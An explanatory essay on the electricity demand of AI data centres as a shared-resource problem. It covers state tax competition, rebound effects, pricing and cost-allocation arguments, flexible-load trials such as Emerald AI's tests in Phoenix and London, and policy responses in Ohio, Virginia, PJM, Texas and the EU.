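States compete for data centres by cutting taxes. Suppose two states would each host five sites, and each site would pay $50 million a year in tax, giving each state $250 million. If one state cuts the tax to $40 million and attracts all ten sites, it collects $400 million and the other collects nothing. The second state then sets a lower tax, and the two keep undercutting each other. They may end up with five sites each, as before, but collect almost no tax.

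McKenna Beck of NRDC calls the competition between states for data centres a "race to the bottom" in *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, and says that few of the tax incentives come with meaningful requirements. In June 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois paused his state's incentives. A state that does this alone is in the same position as a single firm that cuts its load, because developers can build in a neighbouring state.

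Shared electricity markets strengthen a state's incentive to attract data centres. A state with a tenth of PJM's peak load pays roughly a tenth of any rise in capacity charges that its new data centres cause, while its own towns keep the property taxes and construction jobs. Countries also compete for data centres. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) cites an average grid tariff discount of 7% for data centres in many Southeast Asian countries, compared with a typical industrial customer.

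Utilities have their own reason to welcome new demand. American Affairs describes a "spend more, make more" system, in which a regulated utility's profit depends on how much capital it has invested. If regulators allow a 10% return on the half of an investment that shareholders finance, a $1 billion programme of power plants and lines earns shareholders $50 million a year. Persuading a data centre to use less power at peak times might make the programme unnecessary, but it would earn shareholders nothing unless regulators rewarded it.

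The people who use language models see almost none of these costs. At 15 cents per kWh, roughly what an American household pays, the electricity for a short chatbot answer costs about 0.005 cents. Someone who gave up ten such answers a day would save about 1.2 kWh a year, or 20 cents. Heavy use of agents takes more electricity. Five coding tasks a day at 150 Wh each use about 274 kWh a year, which costs $41 and is 2.6% of a household's electricity. But a user with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for another task until reaching the plan's limit, so even this larger cost barely influences whether they run it.

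### Rebound

Greater efficiency may not reduce total resource use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. This added use is called rebound, and when it cancels the whole saving, it is known as the Jevons paradox.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to price:

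change in energy use = change in energy per task × change in number of tasks

Suppose a better model halves both the energy and the price of a task. If the number of tasks rises by about 1.5% for each 1% fall in price, the number of tasks grows 2.8-fold and total energy use rises by 41%. If it rises by 0.5% for each 1%, the number of tasks grows 1.4-fold and total energy use falls by 29%.

The size of the rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Electricity may be only a tenth of the price of a task, with chips and buildings making up most of the rest. A better cooling system or power supply that halves the electricity then lowers the price by just 5%. Even if people respond strongly to the lower price, the number of tasks rises by about 8%, and energy use still falls by 46%. A smaller or better-designed model also saves chip time, so it cuts the price much more and can cause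 a larger rebound. Most of Google's reported savings per prompt came from better models.

The evidence of rebound in AI is suggestive but incomplete. Google's total electricity use grew by 37% in its latest reporting year, even though its prompts used less energy. The IEA estimates that electricity use at the world's AI data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while the arithmetic that leading chips do per joule has been growing by about 40% a year. If the whole fleet improved at that rate, those sites did about 2.1 times as much arithmetic as the year before. But these figures don't separate rebound from the growth that new users, better models and heavy investment would have caused anyway. Measuring rebound would require knowing how much people would have used if prices had not fallen.

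Efficiency kept pace with demand in the 2010s, but people are now moving to much larger tasks as well as requesting more of the same ones.

In the five-firm game, an efficiency gain with strong rebound raises the value of a unit of load. If b rises from 100 to 150, the best total load rises from 50 to 75, but the total the firms choose rises from 83.3 to 125. The excess grows from 33.3 to 50, so a charge or a limit is still needed even though efficiency raises the benefits of computing.

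### The case for better prices

Some critics of the commons comparison say the problem is a regulated monopoly that sells electricity at the wrong price. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, blames market rules for higher household bills. ITIF argues that similar growth in data centre demand has not raised bills by similar amounts everywhere, as it would if that demand inherently raised bills. In some regions customers pay to reserve power plants on the basis of demand forecasts, so bills can rise before the expected data centres are built. In others, generators earn money only for the electricity they deliver.

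This is a good argument for changing the rules, especially since customers are paying for data centres that do not yet exist. It is weaker as an argument that demand does not matter, because a shortage can raise prices in one region but not in another that has more spare plants or builds them faster, as Texas has done.

Economic theory firmly supports the case for better tariffs. Crampes and Estache model the arrival of a data centre in a power market whose capacity cannot grow at first. In the short run, existing users pay more and consume less. If the newcomer then finances all the capacity it needs, the price and existing users' consumption return to their previous levels. In their model, good pricing protects everyone without any limit on data centres.

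But a tariff can do this only for the costs it covers. One that makes a data centre pay for its own substation does nothing about the capacity price that every customer in PJM pays. A regional charge for capacity could address that price, but not carbon dioxide emissions or the rivalry between developers. Timing matters too, because a developer may finish a site years before a utility finishes the plants and lines that serve it.

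Political pressure also tends to keep prices low when high prices are most needed. Hardin described a town in Massachusetts that covered its parking meters for the Christmas shopping season, which made parking free when demand was greatest. PJM's price cap has a partly similar effect. It makes capacity cheaper for data centres during a shortage, although it also protects households.

*Speed to Power*, from the American campaign group National Taxpayers Union, recommends that states favour wholesale and retail competition over the monopoly and remove regulatory bottlenecks. Competition among power suppliers could reward faster construction, but it would not by itself give anyone the right to exclude others from a shared reserve.

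### Higher prices as a transfer

Another objection is that although data centres raise prices, this is not a social loss. When a new buyer bids up the price of a house, whoever buys it pays more and the seller gains the same amount. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and in a competitive market it does not indicate waste.

Suppose, in a simple version of the market that Crampes and Estache describe, that a region has 10 GW of plants and a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents to supply. Existing customers buy all 10 GW at that price and 1 GW less for each cent the price rises. A data centre company would buy 8 GW at 10 cents and 1 GW less for each extra cent. If there is no time to build more plants, the price rises to 14 cents, at which existing customers buy 6 GW and the company buys 4 GW.

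| | Gain or loss per hour |
|---|---|
| Existing customers | −$320,000 |
| Data centre company | +$80,000 |
| Owners of power plants | +$400,000 |
| Total | +$160,000 |

The region as a whole gains because some of the power has moved to a buyer who values it more, but existing customers still lose $320,000 an hour. If the data centre instead paid for 8 GW of new plants at 10 cents per kWh, the price would stay at 10 cents, existing customers would lose nothing and the company would gain $320,000 an hour. Real households cut back much less when prices rise than in this example, so a real shortage would push the price higher.

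In the market simulations by Kay and colleagues, data centres raised payments for power, and plant owners kept about 37% of the increase as profit. Most of the rest paid for the fuel and equipment used to generate more electricity.

The argument that the higher payments are a transfer is therefore partly right. It does not apply to air pollution or blackout risk, which are losses that nobody gains from. It also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Phenomenal World (2026) cites a report that about one in six American households was behind on its utility bills early in the year. Public policy can reasonably address a transfer from these households to the owners of power plants, even if the transfer wastes nothing.

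Crampes and Estache also consider where the benefits go. Much of a data centre's output may serve customers elsewhere, and an authority that counts only local benefits could reasonably refuse a site that brings few of them. Two states with identical grids could therefore reach different decisions.

### Whether the demand is worth its cost

Data centres also provide services people want. ITIF objects that judging AI by its total electricity use ignores the value of those services, and it proposes standard measures of energy per unit of useful work. It also cites IEA figures in which data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

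A high private value alone would not change the result of the five-firm game. When households pay half the costs, firms build 1⅔ times the load at which a unit's cost equals its worth, and doubling b doubles both loads. Benefits to people outside the firms would matter, such as a medical discovery or a free service that users would have paid for. At the load of 166.7, each unit would have to bring outsiders a benefit of 66.7 for society to break even, and 233.3 for that load to be the best choice.

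If the firms paid all their own costs, an outside benefit of 66.7 would make their unrestrained total of 83.3 exactly right. Someone who thinks AI brings large benefits that its developers cannot charge for can therefore oppose limits and still support full pricing. When costs are shifted to households, the outside benefit has to be much larger to justify the load that firms choose, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that benefit.

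### When users govern a commons themselves

Hardin thought that users of a commons could not avoid overusing it without coercion from a wider authority. Ostrom and her colleagues collected hundreds of studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that many groups had made and enforced their own rules, some for centuries, while others had failed.

In laboratory experiments, Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker had eight people play a game with the same structure as the one above. Under the payoffs they set, self-interested players would take 64 units in total, but the group would earn the most by taking 36. Players who stayed anonymous and could not talk took more than 64. When they could talk face to face, many groups agreed on lower totals and mostly kept to them. Groups that also chose their own system of fines reached about 90% of the best possible result.

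Ostrom drew eight design principles from the long-lived cases and explains them in her chapter in Ingram and Hong. Her student Michael Cox coded 33 studies that had tested the principles, and 24 (73%) supported them moderately or strongly. The last column below is a judgement based on how American grids and water systems treat data centres.

| Design principle | How far data centres meet it |
|---|---|
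| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly. Operators know who is connected, but any developer can apply to join. |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | Partly. Capacity charges follow peak load, but households also pay for sites not yet built. |
| A say in the rules for those affected | Weakly. Companies take part directly, while households depend on regulators and consumer advocates. |
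| Monitoring by people accountable to the users | Partly. Utilities meter every site, but many companies keep the figures confidential. |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Mostly absent. NERC's alert of May 2026 carried none. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Weakly. *The Oregonian* needed 13 months to obtain Google's water figures. |
| Freedom for users to make their own rules | Mixed. Towns control land and water, but federal regulators oversee the wholesale market. |
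| Layers of organisation, from local to regional | Yes. Towns, state regulators, grid operators and FERC each have a part. |

The lack of penalties matters more than the size of the likely fines would suggest. Ostrom was surprised to find that many successful groups imposed a first fine far too small to outweigh the gain from cheating. She concluded that these fines worked mostly by showing offenders that others had noticed and showing everyone else that someone was checking, so people who kept the rules did not feel like fools. Data centre owners who pay for ride-through equipment have no such assurance if a neighbouring site can disconnect without penalty.

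Making rules is itself a commons problem. Ostrom points out that everyone in the group benefits from a good rule, whether or not they helped write it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Her cases show that people sometimes make rules anyway, especially when they trust each other and depend heavily on the resource.

Data centre developers have some of these advantages. The largest are few, they deal with each other often, and satellites let outsiders check roughly what each is building. But they can move to another region when one runs short, which fishers in a bay cannot easily do. An agreement between rivals to limit what they build could also breach competition law. And if the agreement excluded households, the firms would have no reason to count the costs that others pay, so the total would be well above the best one, as the model's result of 100 instead of 50 suggests.

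Some rules of the kind Ostrom described would not need a fixed limit on load. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of software that moves flexible computing to hours when the grid's power is cleaner, which matches use to the condition of the shared resource. Software could also move computing away from hours when reserves are low. If only one company did this, a rival could use the freed peak capacity for a new site, so the rule would have to cover every large user on the grid.

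## Trials of data centres that reduce power on request

Peaks in demand determine how many power plants a region needs, but they last only a few hours at a time. A data centre that drew less power in those hours would strain the grid less and lose little computing. Emerald AI, an American start-up that sells software for making such cuts, has been testing this since 2025 with NVIDIA, several utilities and EPRI. Google has begun to promise such cuts in its contracts with utilities.

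### Ways to cut the load

Operators can cap the power of each chip. Software lowers the clock speed, which allows a lower voltage. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. If both fall by 10%, this power falls by 27% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73), while the work slows by 10% at most. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, found that jobs slowed only a little at caps close to the chip's 400 W rating and much more at lower ones. Pretraining slowed more than inference or fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialised text.

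Pausing a training job saves more power at once. The software saves a copy of the model, stops the job, and later resumes from the copy, so the job loses little except time. But idle chips still draw power. If they draw 20% of their maximum, as Smith and colleagues assume, an operator has to pause 31% of the chips to cut the total draw of all the chips by 25%. The operator can also restart a job on fewer chips and let it run more slowly.

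Operators can move inference to a region where the grid has spare power. Users would hardly notice the extra distance, but the operator needs idle chips in that region, and those are scarcest in the afternoon, when users are busiest. The move also adds load to that region's grid.

Batteries can lower a site's grid draw without any loss of computing. Reducing a 100 MW site's draw by a quarter would take 75 MWh of storage for three hours or 250 MWh for ten, and the site would have to recharge the batteries from the grid later. Backup generators can run for longer, but they pollute the air nearby. Cutting back on cooling saves less power, since everything except the computers uses only about 13% of the electricity at a site with a PUE of 1.145.

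### Phoenix, May 2025

Colangelo and colleagues, who work for Emerald AI and its partners, tested the company's software on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities asked for the cluster to cut its power by 25%, hold the cut for three hours of peak demand, take 15 minutes to ramp down and up, and not exceed its earlier level afterwards. The cluster did this on 1 and 3 May 2025. It met its targets in all 33 experiments, which lasted three to six hours each and covered 212 jobs.

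Each job had a tag that let it slow down by at most 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% on average over those hours. No job exceeded its limit, but the limits were generous. Weighted by the number of chips on each job, they allowed the cluster to lose between 25% and 38% of its output, depending on the mix of work, so the software could have met them even if output had fallen as much as power.

The cluster's real-time inference jobs ran at full speed throughout. In one mix they occupied 44% of the chips, so the other jobs had to cut their power by about 44% to reach a 25% cut overall. At a site where real-time inference took 80% of the power, stopping all other jobs would cut the total by only 20%.

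Colangelo and colleagues also measured the power of the GPUs rather than of the whole site, which a utility has to supply. In Google's measurement of a text prompt, accelerators used 58% of the electricity. At that share, a 25% cut in GPU power would lower a site's draw by about 15%, or somewhat more as the cooling slowed down.

### London and the other trials

The Phoenix test was part of DCFlex, a programme that EPRI started in October 2024 and now has more than 65 members. The other two of its first three sites are testing different things, according to Sweeney (2025). Google is shifting cloud computing in Lenoir, North Carolina, and Schneider Electric and Data4 are testing in Paris whether equipment can stay connected through grid faults. Six more sites joined in February 2026, according to Compass Datacenters' *EPRI's DCFlex Initiative Expands to Nine Demonstration Sites Across U.S.,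 Europe*.

Emerald AI and NVIDIA have completed five trials, which NVIDIA's *Increasing Compute Density, Agentic and Physical AI* (2026) lists.

| Place | NVIDIA chips | What the partners tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 A100 | A cut during peak demand |
| Chicago | 80 H100 | Jobs unknown to the software in advance |
| London | 96 B300 | Orders sent directly by a grid company |
| Illinois and Virginia | 160 H100 | Moving work between regions |
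| Oregon | 144 GB300 | Live orders from a utility, with real workloads |

Together the trials used 736 chips, which would draw about 1 MW. The slides give the power reduction in Phoenix as 40%, but the paper reports 25%.

The London trial is the best documented. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes five days in December 2025 in which EPRI and National Grid, which owns transmission lines in Britain, sent 22 orders to a 130 kW cluster, some without notice. The cluster met all of more than 200 power targets. It cut its draw by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another, and it held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. During a ten-hour cut of 10%, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed, while lower-priority jobs took most of the slowdown.

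This trial is better evidence of control than the Phoenix trial, because outsiders chose the timing, the software had no advance information about which jobs would start, and meters on the racks provided a check on the chips' own readings. It is poor evidence of what customers would accept. Every job was a form of training, so nobody was waiting for an answer, and the operator had taken the cluster out of production for the test, according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*.

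The partners also re-enacted the surge in demand when British football viewers put their kettles on at half-time. According to NVIDIA's slides, the cluster helped to ease a national spike of 1 GW. It cut its power use by 35%, or about 45 kW, which is roughly what 15 kettles use.

A much larger test is due in Manassas, Virginia, at a 96 MW site with about 25,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that the site would open in the first half of 2026. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026) still listed it as due "later this year". The same article says a data centre in California cut its entire load during a period of peak demand, but this is the company's account, and the article doesn't give the site's size or the method. A site can stop drawing power from the grid only by stopping work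 or by running on its own batteries or generators, so the event is weak evidence of how far computing can slow down.

### Google's contracts

Google has gone further than other companies in committing by contract to reduce power on request. It began by postponing non-urgent tasks, such as processing YouTube videos, and has done this to help grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan. In 2024 it reduced machine-learning work during three grid events for the public utility in Omaha, Nebraska. In 2025 it signed its first contracts to do this regularly, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, according to Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*.

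Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, adds Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, and puts the total that Google has agreed to cut at 1 GW. Utilities can count on this capacity when they plan, so new data centres can connect sooner. Neither post reports how often utilities have asked for cuts, how many hours of cuts they may request, or what they pay.

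Google says only some locations will offer flexibility, because services such as Search and Maps, and cloud customers in healthcare, need high reliability. Google can choose which of its own jobs to delay, an advantage few others share, because it owns the data centres, designs its own chips and runs much of the work itself. A company that rents space to others has to persuade its tenants to delay theirs.

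### How much new load the grid could take

The usual argument for flexibility rests on a Duke University study, *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). It estimates how much constant new load the existing American power system could serve if the new customers reduced their draw whenever demand would otherwise exceed its past peak. Average demand is only about 53% of the peak, so the system has spare capacity in most hours.

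They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the country's peak load. For each area they set one limit for summer and one for winter, equal to the highest demand of that season in the nine years. Then they added a constant load to every hour and calculated

share curtailed = energy above the limit, summed over the year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose the limit is 100 GW and the new load is 5 GW. If existing demand exceeds 95 GW in 40 hours of the year, by 2 GW on average, the new load has to cut its use by 80 GWh, or 0.18% of the 43,800 GWh it could use. Norris and colleagues averaged this share over the nine years and searched for the size of new load that gave a chosen average.

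| Share curtailed | New load (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

The 98 GW is close to the roughly 104 GW of new connections in Smith and colleagues' central forecast for 2024 to 2030. PJM alone could take 18 GW.

However, the cuts would often have to be deeper than those in the trials. Colangelo and colleagues cite the Duke work to say that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW, but in the 0.5% case, 71 of the 177 hours require a cut of more than 25%, and 22 require more than 50%. In the hour of record demand, existing demand alone reached the limit, so the new load would have had to leave the grid completely. Computing could still continue if data centres switched to on-site generators, which Norris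 and colleagues count as curtailment.

The calculation leaves out transmission limits, plant breakdowns and the time plants take to change their output. A region may have enough plants while the line into northern Virginia is full, and a data centre there would then need to cut back in many more hours or wait for a new line. Norris and colleagues warn that the result is not an accurate estimate of the load that could be added. They note that it may also be too low, because planners hold reserves above the past peak. PJM's reserve margin has since fallen below its target.

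In the area served by Arizona Public Service, one of the utilities in the Phoenix trial, 92% of the curtailment falls in summer. The study assumes that the new load is constant, but a data centre with dry cooling draws the most power on the hottest afternoons, so it would have to cut more than the table shows.

### Who would agree to be cut

Researchers have known for years that data centres can reduce power on request. A Berkeley Lab study of 2012 found that a 10% cut typically took 6 to 15 minutes. Few operators joined the programmes that pay for such cuts. Norris and colleagues say this is because contracts with customers penalise interruptions, tenants have to agree, and the payments have been small. David Mytton, a data centre specialist, called the research "completely disconnected from commercial realities", as quoted in a Utility Dive article by Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald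 AI.

The objection has been sound at past prices. Take a 100 MW site with about 71,000 chips, at 1.4 kW each, and suppose that a chip earns $2 an hour. Curtailing 0.5% of its energy, the equivalent of 44 hours at a standstill, loses 3.1 million chip-hours, worth $6.2 million, if output falls in line with power. The electricity it does not use would cost only about $0.4 million at PJM's 2025 wholesale price. If PJM credited the whole 100 MW as capacity, the site would gain

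100 MW × $28.92 × 365 days ≈ $1.1 million a year at the 2024/25 price

100 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $11.9 million a year at the 2028/29 price

In this example, PJM's price has risen enough to make the cuts worthwhile unless the operator's chips earn more than about $4 an hour. The $2 figure is an assumption, and a developer racing to finish a model may value its time far more highly.

Faster connection is a much stronger incentive. A site that gives up 0.5% of its computing each year loses the equivalent of 1.8 days, so connecting a week earlier makes up for almost four years of cuts. This is why Emerald AI markets flexibility as what Fortune (2026) calls a "fast pass" to the grid. A programme in Santa Clara, California, offers flexible sites faster and larger connections, and in September 2026 Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA formed an alliance to ask for similar terms elsewhere. *Emerald AI,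 Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) sets out its principles.

Cutting load in a shortage is also a commons problem. Rivals that keep running share the benefit, so each operator would rather leave the cutting to others. Offering early connection partly solves this, because a utility can reserve quick connections for operators that promise to cut, whereas everyone on the grid benefits when it is reliable.

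But the site gets that reward when it connects, before it has to make any cuts. After that, its operator gains by running through a shortage unless it faces a penalty or the utility can switch the site off. The alliance accepts that obligations should be settled before a site connects and that commitments should be verifiable. British "non-firm" connections go further by letting the grid company cut a customer's supply to zero, usually without payment. Texas has made emergency curtailment compulsory for large new sites. Existing data centres already have connections, so their operators have little reason to volunteer unless they are paid or want to expand.

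Each flexible site added to the grid leaves less spare capacity for the others. By the Duke figures, raising the new load from 98 to 126 GW increases the energy curtailed each year from about 4,300 to 11,000 GWh. The increase equals 2.75% of what the extra 28 GW could use in a year. If all sites share the cuts equally, the newcomers give up only 1% and the older sites bear the rest, as their cuts double from 0.5% to 1%. A developer who signs up for 44 hours of lost computing a year may therefore face 88 once others have joined, unless the contract sets a limit and the utility stops adding load when it reaches that limit.

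## Results of pledges, tariffs and connection limits

Governments and grid operators have tried to manage data centre growth with voluntary promises, special electricity rates, compulsory cuts and bans. Most of these measures took effect on a known date, so one can compare what developers did before and after. The comparison is rough because spending on AI was rising steeply at the same time and would have raised demand under almost any rule. A local limit can also look successful while developers build the same sites elsewhere.

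### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with President Trump. The American Public Power Association reports that they promised to build, bring or buy enough new power supply for their needs and to pay for infrastructure upgrades. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, described the promise more broadly in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), saying that new data centres "would not increase electricity prices for residential consumers".

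The two promises differ because a company could pay for every power line it uses and still raise the capacity price for everyone in PJM, if its data centre opens before the new power plants do.

The pledge is not binding. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted the next day that it contains no specific new policies and leaves state and local regulators to protect customers. By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed, according to Boak and Daly's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026).

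Little new supply has appeared so far. PJM's July auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, but four months is far too short to build a power plant, so this is almost no evidence of whether the companies will keep their word. Their response to binding rules is more informative. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies that had signed the pledge were opposing a state bill that would hold them to it. A company might object to a bill's details and still intend to pay its share, but households cannot enforce the pledge as they could a law.

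The pledge may have some influence through regulators. Ohio's utility commission cited it in August when it issued an order on data centres' energy costs. A committee of the House of Representatives has also approved a bill that would require data centres to pay for grid upgrades.

### Ohio's tariff

In 2023 AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped connecting new data centres in central Ohio because the grid there was short of capacity. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 GW by the summer of 2025. AEP Ohio's existing customers together use 8 to 10.5 GW at their peak. In July 2025 the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, ordered the utility to create a special tariff, which ended the halt (PUCO, 2025).

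AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites of 25 MW or more. The developer pays up to $100,000 for a study and then signs a contract for up to 12 years, including up to four years in which the load grows. It must pay for a minimum amount of capacity, up to 85% of what it reserved, whether or not it uses any. A 500 MW site that draws only 200 MW therefore pays for 425 MW.

This makes duplicate requests expensive. Suppose that the charge is $10 per kilowatt each month, a round figure chosen for illustration, and that a developer reserves 500 MW with the slowest growth the tariff allows:

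minimum payments over 12 years ≈ $553 million

collateral = 50% of that ≈ $277 million

A developer that signed for the same campus in four places under such a tariff would have to post about $1.1 billion in collateral. Companies with a high credit rating and cash of more than ten times the collateral are exempt, which probably includes the largest technology companies, but exempt companies still owe the minimum payments. Leaving early saves little, because a customer with a four-year build-up can cancel only after nine years and must pay an exit fee equal to another three years of minimum payments.

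| Stage | Requested load (MW) |
|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | About 30,000 |
| Developers who paid for a study | 13,023 |
| Developers who signed contracts by February 2026 | 5,642 |

The total fell by about 57% at each stage, which AEP Ohio credits to the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in court, says the 30,000 MW was only a claim to the media and that the utility has not lowered the forecast it sends to PJM (The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026)).

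The manufacturers' objection applies mainly to the first fall. A $100,000 study fee is tiny compared with the cost of a large data centre, so developers who would not pay it, or could not show that they controlled a site, probably had no firm project. The second fall is better evidence that the tariff worked, because those developers had paid for a study and dropped out only after they saw the contract. Some may have left because of the connection date rather than the price.

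The tariff does not seem to have reduced how much computing developers want to build in Ohio. In October the utility's parent company, American Electric Power, reported that its contracts with large customers across all its states had grown by 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That project is nearly twice the total capacity developers had signed for under the tariff by February.

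The tariff also covers a minority of the load under contract. Developers had signed for 12,219 MW before it took effect, or 68% of the 17,861 MW February total in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Those customers are exempt for now, though AEP Ohio says a pending rate case could change that.

The minimum payments protect other customers from paying for lines that a data centre ordered and never used, but they do not address the price of power. PUCO (2026) partly addressed this in August by requiring a data centre that has chosen its own energy supplier to give 180 days' notice before returning to the utility's standard supply. AEP Ohio will also buy that data centre's energy separately and charge it the whole cost. Neither rule changes the capacity price, which depends on PJM's forecast. Canary Media's *Questionable data center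 forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* reports that critics still blame ambitious forecasts for higher bills in the state.

### Virginia's new rate class

Virginia's regulator, the State Corporation Commission, approved a similar rate for Dominion's largest customers in November 2025. Customers with sites of 25 MW or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the distribution and transmission capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity. The generation requirement goes beyond Ohio's tariff because Dominion owns power plants, while AEP Ohio's customers buy energy from competing suppliers or through auctions. If a developer signs a contract but never builds the data centre, it will still help to pay for a plant that Dominion built to serve it.

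The rate starts in January 2027, so it has no results yet. Researchers measuring its effect will need to account for developers who rushed to sign before that date and those who went elsewhere afterwards.

### FERC's orders and PJM's purchase

Ohio and Virginia can set retail rates, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the transmission system and the wholesale market. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for customers of 50 MW or more that connect above 69 kV. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* sets out the main demands. Operators should finish studies in 60 to 90 days, make customers disclose similar requests elsewhere, and offer new kinds of service to sites that can draw less power from the grid when needed. Each customer would also guarantee a minimum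 payment towards grid costs, so that others do not pay if the project never opens.

The US Energy Department had proposed that large customers pay 100% of the cost of upgrades made for them. A minimum contribution protects other customers if a project fails, but it may leave them paying part of the cost if the project succeeds. Consumer advocates from five states also complained that FERC had not settled who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

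PJM replied in November with a plan to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This is much slower than 60 to 90 days, but a joint study could show whether the new plants can deliver power to the new load.

PJM had also wanted to cut off large customers first in a shortage unless they brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM's reserve is a commons partly because every customer has an equal claim on scarce power, and the rejection leaves that claim largely in place for now.

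PJM's other response is to buy new capacity for the data centres. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes a one-time purchase to fill the 6,831 MW gap left by the auction for 2028/29, with contracts of up to 15 years. PJM would pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt-day:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.4 billion a year

In September FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the cost. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM then called off the bidding it had planned to open the next day. Under the amended plan, bidding would open on 1 March 2027 and the results would come out on 10 May.

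PJM would divide the bill among its zones according to how much large load each expects to add between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29. Most of the cost of a utility's high forecast would then fall on customers in its own zone, whereas the ordinary auction spreads it across the whole region. PJM would charge the zone's electricity suppliers, not the data centres, so households are protected only if state regulators make sure the data centres pay.

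Analysts at the bank Jefferies now think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the same price, that would cost about $128 million a year. Utilities may have removed speculative projects, as AEP Ohio says it did. But a plan that charges for expected growth gives them a reason to forecast too little growth, and if they did, PJM would be short of capacity when the data centres opened.

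Some developers plan to build their own power plants. The Japanese investor SoftBank plans about 10 GW of data centres in Ohio with about 10.2 GW of gas plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). This appears to be the project behind the jump in American Electric Power's contracts. The plants' capacity would exceed the data centres' demand by only 2%, whereas the IEA estimates that a site running on its own turbines needs 30–70% extra capacity. If the data centres draw their full 10 GW, they will need the grid's reserves whenever a few turbines fail.

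### Compulsory cuts in Texas

Texas has gone further than PJM partly because its main grid lies almost entirely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the state can regulate both the customers and the market. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, say whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in Texas, and give details of their backup generators.

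Large sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must also allow the grid operator, ERCOT, to cut them off when it would otherwise have to black out other customers. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell sites with backup generators to use them. The law also created a programme that pays large customers to reduce their load with a day's notice. It left the details to the state's Public Utility Commission.

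Requests to ERCOT for new load totalled 99 GW by February 2025 and more than 200 GW by the end of the year. This is weak evidence against the law, since the commission was still writing the rules and investment in AI was rising rapidly. The growth in requests does suggest that developers did not see the risk of occasional power cuts as a reason to avoid Texas, which fits the high value they place on a quick connection.

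Senate Bill 6 also does little to lower total demand. It changes who loses power first in a shortage, which reduces the harm each new site can do to its neighbours. Sites that connected before the cut-off date are exempt from the strictest requirement, as existing sites are under many of the new reliability standards.

### Reporting and efficiency rules in Europe

As a first step, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their use of electricity, water, renewable energy and waste heat every year. Owners filed the first reports in 2024. Regulators can use the reports to replace estimates with measurements, but the rules keep figures for individual sites confidential. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU, so a town cannot use the reports to find out how much water its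 own data centre uses.

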